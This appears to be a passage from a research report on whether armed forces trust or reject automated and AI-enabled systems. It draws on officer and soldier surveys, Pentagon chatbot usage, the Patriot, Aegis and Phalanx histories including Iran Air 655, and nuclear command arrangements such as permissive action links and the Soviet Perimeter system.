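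A month after the survey, Lushenko warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) that officers may approve systems they do not trust. This undermines the refusal prediction's assumption that distrust leads to rejection. An officer might approve a doubtful system because the alternative is worse, or because superiors have already decided. Lushenko notes in his later paper that senior officers may have no choice about adopting AI if policymakers and military leaders order it, although their rank gives them some freedom over how to develop it and train people to use it. Armed forces could therefore adopt AI rapidly even if surveyed officers report low trust in it, particularly if political leaders push for adoption.

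### Soldiers who would have to fight beside the machines

War-college officers mostly won't serve alongside the weapons they approve. In early 2019, for *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt (2020) asked more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy whether they would deploy in a combat team with robots at each of four levels of independence.

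Almost all the trainees accepted a robot whose every function a person controlled. Only 3 percent were unwilling to deploy with one, and 6 percent were unwilling if the robot carried out some preprogrammed functions by itself. Willingness fell to 52 percent for a robot that could make preprogrammed decisions about using force within a defined area, and about 17 percent were unsure. For a fully autonomous weapon, 42 percent of navy trainees, 48 percent of army trainees and 50 percent of air force trainees were unwilling. None of these figures is above half, although Galliott and Wyatt describe them as a majority. About 13 percent of all trainees were fully willing to deploy with such a weapon.

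The trainees worried most about accuracy and safety. More than 86 percent rated accuracy as an important risk, compared with 83 percent for safety and 59 percent for accountability. They cared little about cost, though defence planners often cite savings as a benefit of autonomy.

The survey's wording probably affected the answers. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that these trainees would refuse to serve with the Phalanx gun, which defends ships and identifies targets automatically, or with the remotely operated turrets on Australian vehicles. Yet some trainees rejected "robots" with no more independence than equipment their forces already used. A hypothetical robot has no test record and no crew to vouch for it, so people must imagine how it would behave. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how they would treat a particular weapon after using it for six months.

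Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed the American controllers who call in air strikes to support ground troops, and the observers who work with them. In a 2017 article for Foreign Affairs, they reported that respondents preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. Lushenko notes that others, especially drone operators, contested the findings. More importantly, the survey is not evidence about AI, because people fly those drones by remote control. It does suggest that people in danger can distrust a machine for reasons unrelated to autonomy or opacity.

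Between December 2023 and September 2024, the US Army's armaments centre surveyed more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, during exercises and online. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the four questionnaires used. The largest had 140 responses and covered robots in general. Another, with 88 responses, collected written opinions on lethal autonomous weapons. Some soldiers said they would never use one. Others wanted a person to give permission or pull the trigger, and a few accepted AI decisions up to and including the attack.

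Many of the soldiers' complaints would apply to any army equipment, such as worries about battery life, weather, weight, network connections and breakdowns. They also wanted things that matter more for AI, including emergency stops and some explanation of how the system had reached its output. Soldiers who gave figures wanted the system to distinguish friend from foe at least 90 percent of the time, and some demanded 100 percent with no chance of friendly fire, which no weapon or human crew can guarantee.

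In a third questionnaire, Mezzacappa and colleagues asked how confident the AI would have to be before a soldier acted on its advice. The average answer was 70 to 80 percent, but only 22 people responded, and only 10 responded to the fourth questionnaire. An 80 percent confidence score also does not necessarily mean that the AI is right 80 percent of the time. The researchers advise caution about these thresholds and admit that their questions should have distinguished more clearly between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons.

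The soldiers' requests for information are more useful. They wanted explanations, but also how often the system had succeeded and failed on similar missions. Decision-makers especially wanted to try the system themselves in bad conditions, and after that to hear from soldiers who had. On this evidence, soldiers care about explainability but don't see it as a substitute for a track record.

### Rank, danger and purpose

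Junior people may trust AI more than their superiors do. In November 2023 Lushenko gave his survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the war-college officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly if these contributed a lot to the mission.

That is hard to reconcile with how careful the West Point cadets were, but the two studies measured different things. A cadet can accept in principle that a weapon will sometimes misidentify its target and still notice when the advice on a screen is wrong. A single survey also can't establish whether cadets and senior officers differ because of generation or experience. If the difference is generational, resistance should fade as the cadets gain rank, but if commanding people in war makes officers more cautious,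 the cadets may come to think like today's senior officers.

The largest gap in this research concerns sergeants and other non-commissioned officers, who train soldiers and often decide whether equipment gets used. Kahn and colleagues recommend studying them, as do Galliott and Wyatt. The US Army's survey may have included some, but it collected little information about who its respondents were.

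The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that danger affects trust in AI. The controllers became choosier when troops were under fire. Among the Australian trainees, 14 percent from the army refused outright to deploy with the third kind of robot, compared with 8 percent from the navy. Galliott and Wyatt point out that army officers expect to fight alongside such machines in complicated places on land. But they note that the trainees had done most of their training together, so the culture of each service cannot fully explain the difference.

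What the AI is used for has the most consistent effect on trust. The officers in Lushenko's study trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and the US soldiers were more comfortable with it finding and identifying targets than attacking them. In the Israeli experiment, participants were most reluctant when a strike would do the most collateral damage. The studies therefore provide stronger evidence that officers and soldiers would refuse autonomous killing than that they would refuse opaque software in general.

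### What these studies cannot show about serving units

West Point cadets are training to be officers, but they have not yet commanded a platoon in combat or had to explain a bad strike to an investigator. Those in the experiment volunteered through an introductory course for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. The short time limits created some pressure but did not reproduce the exhaustion and fear of battle. Lushenko notes the same limit in his own survey, which could not recreate anxiety or lack of sleep.

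Ten rounds are also too few for habits to develop. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The advice in their own experiment was wrong about half the time. A unit whose targeting software has been right every day for three months may stop checking it, even if its officers would have checked it carefully in a classroom. Experience could also reduce trust. Lushenko mentions research in which people began with high trust in AI and lost it as they saw the system fail.

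In a unit, a commander can also order people to use the software, and colleagues may mock anyone who double-checks it. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures requiring personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants could cause bad outcomes even if no individual operator had automation bias. An experiment that tests operators individually would not detect the effect of such procedures.

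### Behaviour: the Pentagon's chatbot service

Figures on actual use avoid some of these problems. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. It had more than one million unique users within two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*) and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September a senior official announced a new high of more than 2 million users in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About 3 million military and civilian personnel have access (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*), so roughly two-thirds of them used it that week.

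The published figures do not all measure the same thing. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) describes the June figure as daily users, but it was more likely a running total, since the total number of users was still below 1.7 million a few weeks later.

Large language models are among the most opaque software, so this level of use is strong evidence that military personnel do not reject tools just for being opaque. It is much weaker evidence that they trust the tools, because their leaders want them to use the service. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it with the words "We are pushing all of our chips in", and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has encouraged staff to use it (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). The totals also combine soldiers with civilian office workers,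 and count someone who asks one question the same as someone who uses the service all day.

Most of the known uses are also far from combat. Early users praised the chatbot for writing memos, making slides and drafting award recommendations, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot You've Probably Never*. If it invents a fact in a memo, the author can usually correct it before anyone is hurt. Still, some officials worried about invented answers and leaks of sensitive data, and some service members doubted it would ever do much more than office work.

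## Which automated weapons did armed forces accept, and which did they reject?

Weapons that can open fire by themselves test soldiers' trust more than an office chatbot does, and they have been in use for longer. Since the early 1980s American forces have had three such systems, and they still have all three. The same forces have cancelled, shelved or hardly used several other machines, some of which had almost no autonomy.

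### Weapons that can fire by themselves

The Phalanx gun, the Aegis naval combat system and the Patriot air-defence system can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American AI-policy group ARI.

Phalanx, the simplest of them, is a fast-firing gun with its own radar that ships carry as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, its computer calculates from an object's speed and course whether the object threatens the ship and, if so, aims and fires. Sailors decide when to switch this mode on and can stop the gun from firing.

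Navies let the Phalanx gun fire unaided because a crew may not have time to respond. A supersonic missile can cover 10 to 40 nautical miles in under a minute, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *47 Seconds From Hell*. In that time, a crew would have to notice the missile, agree that it was hostile and shoot it down. Leaving the gun off is also risky. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was on standby.

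Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and its crew can choose how much of the work to automate. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission before each deployment and prepares "packages" of semi-automatic and fully automatic behaviour. The captain can activate a package when the ship needs it. This gives the crew much of the predictability that Nathan Wood asks for, because they decide in advance how the system will respond.

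Patriot has a more troubled history. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on it from the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, which puts a human in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the human on the loop.

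The contractor adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard's users would already have been in a nuclear war and would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly. Some people in the army wanted automatic mode to be its normal operating mode. Early studies, in which Hawley took part, found that the mode's rules were too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

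That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. The Scuds came too fast for an operator to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched Patriot to automatic, even though its logic was no easier to understand than it had been in 1984. Analysts have long disputed how many Scuds Patriot stopped, but the army came home very pleased with it. Hawley thinks this confidence turned into complacency and then into unwarranted trust.

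### Machines that armed forces dropped or hardly used

Five other American projects might seem to support the refusal prediction.

| System | What it did by itself | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship Tomahawk cruise missile | Searched for a ship beyond the horizon and attacked it | The navy withdrew it in the 1990s without having fired it in combat |
| LOCAAS loitering munition | Was meant to search an area for vehicles and attack them | The air force never fielded it |
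| SWORDS armed ground robot | Very little, since a soldier drove it and fired its gun by remote control | The army sent three to Iraq in 2007 and did not field it widely |
| LS3 robotic mule | Followed a marine over rough ground with a heavy load | The Marine Corps shelved it in 2015 |
| Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun | Found and tracked aircraft for its crew | The defense secretary cancelled it in 1985 |

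The anti-ship Tomahawk fits the prediction best. It could fly hundreds of miles, and by the time it arrived, its target might have sailed away and a merchant ship might be in the same area. The crew that launched it could not call it back. Officers had good reason to be wary of it, but by the time the navy gave it up, the Soviet fleet it was built to fight was also no longer much of a threat.

Discomfort with a weapon that chose its own targets probably counted against LOCAAS too. But air force planners and budget officials cancel many projects for many reasons, and LOCAAS never reached a unit, so front-line users had no chance to refuse it.

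In 2008 an army official mentioned that the machine gun on the SWORDS robot had moved when nobody meant it to, and press reports claimed that the army had pulled the robots out of Iraq as a result. The army and the manufacturer then explained that the faults had occurred in tests before the deployment, and that the robots were still in Iraq. Soldiers had good reason to be wary of a gun that moved unprompted, but the fault was in the hardware, and a person made every decision to fire.

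Marines who tried the LS3 concluded that its petrol engine was so loud that it would give away their position. They would have had the same objection even if they had fully understood its software.

The Sergeant York gun contradicts both of the main predictions. The army wanted this heavily automated weapon, but a civilian, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, stopped it after the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion. He did so because tests had shown that it was little better than the weapons the army already had.

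Only the Tomahawk and LOCAAS would have chosen targets without a person's approval, and only the Tomahawk reached its intended users. These cases are therefore weak evidence for a general rule about armed forces refusing such weapons.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The official investigation, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony almost second by second. It largely, but not completely, supports the common account that Aegis displayed correct data and the crew misread it.

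The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats, which had fired at its helicopter, when the airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. One of the ship's guns jammed, and to aim the other it turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and everyone was thinking about the Stark.

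Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code. Flight 655 answered only with an ordinary civilian code, but the sailor in charge of identification also saw a military one, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. An awkward design probably explains this. He marked the aircraft on his screen as it left the airport and kept it marked for almost 90 seconds, but the device that queried transponders did not follow the marked aircraft and kept receiving replies from the distance where he had first set it. The atmosphere that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered. Aegis's main computer never attached the military code to the airliner.

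From then on, most of the people in the control room believed they were watching an F-14. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, but they did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The airline pilot was busy with his climb and was probably not listening to the distress channel.

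When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending towards the ship, and by the end he was shouting. The aircraft had in fact climbed steadily since take-off and was at about 13,000 feet when Rogers fired. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or swapped the two numbers on his display. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit what he expects. Several sailors later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through only as it fell after the missiles had hit it.

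Aegis did hold the correct altitude, and it was available on a small numerical readout at each console. But the large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude as it changed, and he did not normally use his own readout because he thought his operators were better at it. His air-defence adviser had a readout directly in front of him and did not check it. He testified that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with and found reliable. The investigators could not recover what either man had done at his own console, so it is too simple to say that the altitude was misread. Rogers, who held the firing key, probably never looked at the readout.

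Aegis also could not have shown them that it was an airliner. Its radar operators could not judge the size of an aircraft, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its sailors recalled judging it to be a civilian flight. The captain of the Sides, who saw that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and would not pass close to his ship, decided it was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere.

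The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crowe doubted that the false reports were decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. General George Crist, who ran US Central Command, thought that the last report may have been "pivotal". Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data.

The navy had an interest in that conclusion. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that navy leaders had feared the disaster would discredit Aegis, which was already controversial. But testimony from the Sides matched the tapes, and the senior reviewers also found some fault with the machine. After visiting a mock-up of the control room with Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci, Crowe was convinced that the displays needed redesigning so that a captain could separate vital information from the rest.

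Rogers turned the firing key himself, so this was not a case of an automatic weapon running out of control. The error about altitude was not automation bias either, because the adviser trusted a colleague's voice over a machine that was right. The mistaken identification was closer to automation bias, because one indication from one device convinced nearly everybody.

Fogarty recommended that the navy let the large screens show altitude, make the transponder device follow a marked aircraft, and train crews to fight among civilian traffic. By the time Crist reviewed the report, the regional command had already reworded its radio warnings. Crist issued the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, but it was withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Nobody proposed giving up Aegis. Crowe wanted an Aegis cruiser to stay in the Gulf for as long as Iran might fire its Silkworm anti-ship missiles, because it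 could deal with them better than any other American ship.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

By 2003 the army had trusted Patriot's automatic mode for more than a decade while reducing its crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect. Years later a technical specialist on the army's investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

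During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot had to tell nine Iraqi ballistic missiles apart from coalition aircraft, which flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriot shot down eight of the missiles and probably the ninth. But Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew, so 2 of the system's 11 engagements were against its own side. In a third incident, a US fighter bombed the radar of a Patriot battery that was mistakenly tracking it, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

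The first aircraft was a British Tornado. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The rules let crews fire at such missiles in self-defence, and the crew fired, as they had been trained to do.

Commanders then tried to ensure that somebody took a second look before anything fired, by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby. Soon afterwards, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle wanted to prepare for a possible shot and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, and instead found and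 hit a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the crew knew what they had hit.

The second look made matters worse by turning a routine order to get ready into an order to fire. An army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer because it judged that he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight, and it is hard to disagree, since the officer had not intended to launch anything.

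The Defense Science Board listed several causes. The electronic system for telling friend from foe had performed very badly, as it often had in exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries also received little information from other radars and could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. That might have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile.

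Hawley puts more weight on the army's attitude and training. Crews practised "rote drills" until they qualified for duty, and few of them learned when to doubt the machine. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if regulations require human control. The two explanations are compatible, since a working identification system would have caught errors that these crews could not. But better training might not have been enough. In 2004 the general who ran the army's air-defence school asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that it may be unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably.

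His account is also relevant to the refusal argument. Patriot crews had short training and, as Hawley observed, left their posts before they became truly proficient. Yet they trusted the system too much rather than rejecting it, partly because they did not know it well enough to see where it would fail.

The strongest restriction came from outside the Patriot force. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries fired no more missiles in that campaign. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the air force still had to approve any Patriot shot. Pilots were most at risk from the system's mistakes, and they depended on the batteries' judgement but could not influence it. Any account of front-line resistance in this case should include them.

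The army accepted that Patriot is not always right, added more oversight to decisions to fire, and taught trainees to question how the system had classified an object. It did not lengthen training substantially. In later tests of new software, crews kept making the same sort of mistakes, especially when events departed from the script. The army still kept Patriot, and in 2025 it was planning four new battalions, which would enlarge the force by about a quarter, as Trevithick (2025) reported in *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*.

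ARI argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that how much oversight is possible is largely settled once a weapon is fielded. Hawley partly agrees, because the Pentagon usually leaves serious testing until it is too late to redesign anything. But Patriot's history shows that an armed force can still greatly change how it uses a weapon after fielding it. Crews had orders to avoid automatic mode in 1984, relied on it in 1991, and lost the authority to fire at all in 2003, although Patriot kept the same two basic modes throughout.

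### When automatic fire was acceptable

The clearest thing Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot have in common is that their automatic modes counter missiles that leave people too little time to act. Danger can therefore make users want less control, because a sailor who insists on approving the shot when a missile is seconds away may be killed. Despite his pessimism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is plainly necessary against a mass missile attack, and that operators who trust the machine too little could be overwhelmed.

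But an automatic mode justified by the speed of missiles can also fire at slower aircraft. Patriot attacked the Tornado and the F/A-18 as missiles, though both were aircraft. Vincennes tracked the Iranian airliner, which was flying at about 380 knots, for seven minutes. That was far longer than a supersonic missile would have allowed, but it still wasn't enough time for a crew in the middle of a gun battle.

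The accepted systems are also mainly defensive and work in a limited area around a ship, a base or a group of troops. An object heading straight for a warship at high speed is much more likely to be a threat than a ship that a cruise missile finds at the end of a long flight. But a limited area can still be full of innocent traffic. In 1988, commercial air routes covered at least half of the Persian Gulf, and more than a thousand airline flights crossed it every week.

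An automated weapon doesn't have to be defensive for armed forces to accept it. Israel's Harpy drone searches for radars to attack, but its range of targets is narrow enough that a commander can predict roughly what it will hit. That may make it acceptable in the same way that keeping a weapon close to home does.

The ability to abort also matters, and the anti-ship Tomahawk lacked it, unlike the accepted systems. Fogarty recorded that during the fight in which Vincennes shot down the airliner, one of the ship's Phalanx guns was in automatic anti-aircraft mode with "hold fire" on, so it could track threats while the crew decided whether it fired. Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, but that helps only if they realise in time that something is wrong. The officer who gave the order before the F/A-18 shootdown did not know that he had started an attack.

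These features make automatic fire more acceptable, but they don't guarantee that armed forces will adopt a weapon. The Sergeant York gun was defensive, worked at short range and had a crew who could stop it, but it failed because it didn't shoot down aircraft well enough. SWORDS gave a soldier complete control and still saw little use. The sample is small, almost entirely American and limited to cases that became famous, so less well-known weapons might show a different pattern.

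Political leaders did little in these cases to force automation on reluctant officers. Weinberger cancelled an automated gun that the army wanted. In the late 1980s Congress barred funding for certain strategic missile defences that could fire without an "affirmative human decision". Hawley treats that law as also applying to systems such as Patriot, though the passage he quotes covers only defences against missiles early in their flight. He writes that in practice officials considered "positive human control" satisfied if somebody was sitting at the console.

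## Who wanted automation in nuclear command, and who resisted it?

American presidents pushed reluctant officers to accept locks on nuclear weapons because they feared that somebody would fire one without permission. The Soviet Union came closer to automating a nuclear strike, with a system for ordering one after its leaders were dead, though most accounts agree that officers in a bunker still had to take the last step.

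### The always/never dilemma

A government that relies on nuclear weapons to deter attack needs them to always work when a legitimate authority orders a launch, even after a surprise attack. Otherwise, an enemy might hope to get away with striking first. The government also needs the weapons never to go off by accident or be fired without authorization. In testimony to the US Senate, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) called this the "always/never dilemma" and described it as central to nuclear command. He also warned that the subject is highly classified and that outsiders struggle to assess the details that matter most.

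The two demands conflict because a measure that serves one often harms the other. A coded lock on a missile stops a rogue crew from launching it. If an attack destroys the headquarters that holds the code, the lock stops a loyal crew too. Giving the crew the code in advance solves that problem but removes the protection against a rogue crew.

Machinery can also fail on the "never" side. Bruce Blair (2015), a former launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, quotes the 1962 crew manual for Minuteman, an American missile kept in underground silos. After one kind of alarm, "a single error or additional malfunction could initiate a countdown sequence". The crew could prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes by calibrating the missile. After that, Blair writes, the only remedy was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid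 opened.

According to *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, a book edited by George Perkovich and Ariel Levite, policymakers early in the nuclear age added a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones. Political leaders and officers tend to disagree about this control. Officers prepare to carry out a launch order, and a missile that stays locked when the order comes is useless to them. Political leaders also have to worry about an officer who acts without an order.

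But they don't always take these sides. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, describes states moving between "delegative" control, which gives commanders more freedom to fire, and "assertive" control, which keeps that power at the centre. The balance depends on how urgent a fast response seems, on domestic politics, and on how well civilians and officers get on.

### Eisenhower's advance authority

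In late 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, approved instructions that let top commanders use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without asking him first, a practice known as pre-delegation. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that gets government records declassified, published the first documentary proof in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

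The instructions covered attacks that left too little time, or no means, to reach higher authority. The National Security Archive gives two examples: a sudden Soviet attack on major American forces in Europe, and missiles launched at the United States when nobody could reach the president. Commanders with this authority included the heads of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, and the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the air force's long-range bombers and missiles.

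Presidents were willing to allow what the National Security Archive calls the "almost automatic" use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers, under a standing order that a person would carry out. Like the navy with its Phalanx guns, Eisenhower worried about having too little time, but he delegated the decision to other people rather than to a machine. The Archive's documents also show presidents trying to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances.

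Presidents Kennedy and Johnson seem to have kept the instructions in force. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that censors had removed much of the text and it was unclear how many commanders held the authority. The newspaper's sources said some elements of pre-delegation still existed in 1998.

### Kennedy's locks

By the early 1960s the United States had placed many nuclear weapons in Europe and assigned some to its allies' forces. Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements for controlling those weapons were legal. According to the National Security Archive, American officials feared "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to put locks on them.

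The lock was the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Kennedy ordered it in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), choosing among options set out by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The order covered every nuclear weapon in or bound for NATO commands, whether held by American or allied forces. On an American unit's weapons, the lock could stop an American officer who acted alone, though it couldn't stop an ally from taking over the unit's chain of command.

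Officers objected mainly that a lock might jam or the code might not arrive in time, which would violate the "always" half of the dilemma. Damn Interesting's *I've Got the Same Combination on My Luggage*, a popular retelling and a weak source, attributes this worry to Strategic Air Command. The worry is at least consistent with the navy's practice of keeping such locks off its missile submarines throughout the Cold War, since a submerged submarine is one of the hardest places to reach with a message.

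The officers were resisting a device that has no autonomy and that any officer can understand. They cared whether their weapons would work, much like the soldiers who complained about drones that could not fly in bad weather. The civilians used the lock to take an option away from officers. A human being still decided whether to use the weapons, and the lock made it more likely that this person would be the president or someone he had authorised.

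### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

In the most famous story about resistance to the locks, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, had coded locks installed on Minuteman missiles, and Strategic Air Command defeated them by setting every code to 00000000. There is much better evidence for the story's claim about the equipment than for its claim about officers' motives.

Blair had said publicly that a launch code of eight zeros remained in use until 1977. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that when the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the military answered that no such code had ever been used to enable a Minuteman missile.

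Blair replied by citing the air force's own manuals. The launch centre had a panel with eight small wheels for a code, and a 1973 manual instructed crews to leave them at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. A crew member turned a switch to unlock the missiles, and then the crew turned their keys. Blair recalled that the wheels stayed at zero throughout, and said thousands of other veterans could confirm it. By March 1978 the manual had a new step in which the crew entered an unlock code sent with the launch order.

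Strategic Air Command's declassified history for 1977 supports him. It describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and so end their "independent launch capability". The air force's denial may rest on a narrow meaning of "code", but the history is hard to reconcile with the idea that the panel had been an obstacle to an unauthorised launch, since for about 15 years the crews had what they needed to unlock their missiles.

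Blair's documents show why the air force finally installed a working lock, though not that anyone chose zeros to defy McNamara. The reason had little to do with civilian pressure. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by having fewer crews, so each crew would be on duty more often. To make this bearable, it decided to let one of the two officers in a launch centre nap. That weakened the rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear weapons, and the new lock made up for it. A military organisation therefore used a machine to replace part of a person's job, but that part was guarding against misuse, and humans still made the launch decision.

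### How Perimeter was meant to work

Soviet planners feared a strike that would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. In the 1960s, the General Staff sent launch orders to missile units over the general military communications network, according to Podvig (2025), a researcher on Russian nuclear forces. A nuclear attack could destroy such links. The Soviet Union therefore built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, which went on duty in 1985.

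The journalist David Hoffman gives the fullest account in his book *The Dead Hand* (2009). Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes his description, and Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, adds some details. In outline, it was meant to work like this:

1. In a crisis, a "higher authority" that feared a nuclear attack would switch the system on. Hoffman calls this the permission sanction.
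2. Duty officers would go to a deep bunker built as a hardened concrete globe.
3. Sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring ground tremors, light and air pressure.
4. The system would check whether the bunker had lost all communication with the leadership.
5. If permission had come, the sensors had detected explosions and communications were dead, the officers could launch special command missiles.
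6. These would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles that had survived, which would then take off even if their own crews were dead.

Soviet designers also considered a version without the officers, in which a computer would order a launch directly from sensor data. Hoffman writes that the Soviet authorities decided against it, but it is less certain who made that decision. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told the American analyst John Hines in 1993 that he and his colleagues had designed an automatic system, and that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev of the General Staff had rejected it. But this is one engineer's memory of a secret argument, and other Soviet veterans in the same series of interviews described the finished system as more automatic than Hoffman does.

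The duty officers would have had one decision left, whether to launch the command missiles. By then their superiors would have given permission in advance, the instruments would have indicated explosions, and nobody would be answering the telephone. An officer could still refuse, but he would have had almost no independent way to check the instrument readings. Formally, a human would have been in the loop, but only an unusual officer would have done anything except what the system indicated.

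Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, thought it made war less likely because automating part of the response gave leaders more time to think. A leader who received an unclear warning of attack could switch the system on and wait, because retaliation would follow if the attack turned out to be real. Otherwise, he would have had only minutes to choose between firing at once and perhaps never firing at all. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, accepts that safeguards kept the system from being fully automatic, but worries that it could turn a single accident into a nuclear holocaust. Perimeter might reduce the risk of a hasty decision by leaders while adding a risk of its own once they had switched it on.

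### How few witnesses there are

Most of what Western readers know about Perimeter comes from a few connected people. Blair revealed it to a wide audience in a *New York Times* article in October 1993. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* pointed out that a widely read *Wired* account was based on an interview with Yarynich. Hoffman also relied on Yarynich, Blair worked with him, and Podvig cites his 2003 book on nuclear command. Where these accounts agree, it may be because they share a source.

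Yarynich was well placed to know. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), he had proved that a radio signal could get out of a command post inside a mountain, and his superiors then gave him the job of perfecting Perimeter. But he was one man describing a secret system, and the published accounts still differ on basic points. Beudot says there were three officers in the bunker, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of the *Wired* article mentions a single man with a launch button.

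Perimeter's current state is also unclear. Viktor Yesin, a retired general of Russia's missile forces, has said that it still works and has improved, but that it could launch only the missiles that survived an enemy's first strike. Warrior Maven notes that he did not explain what had improved.

### Petrov's false alarm

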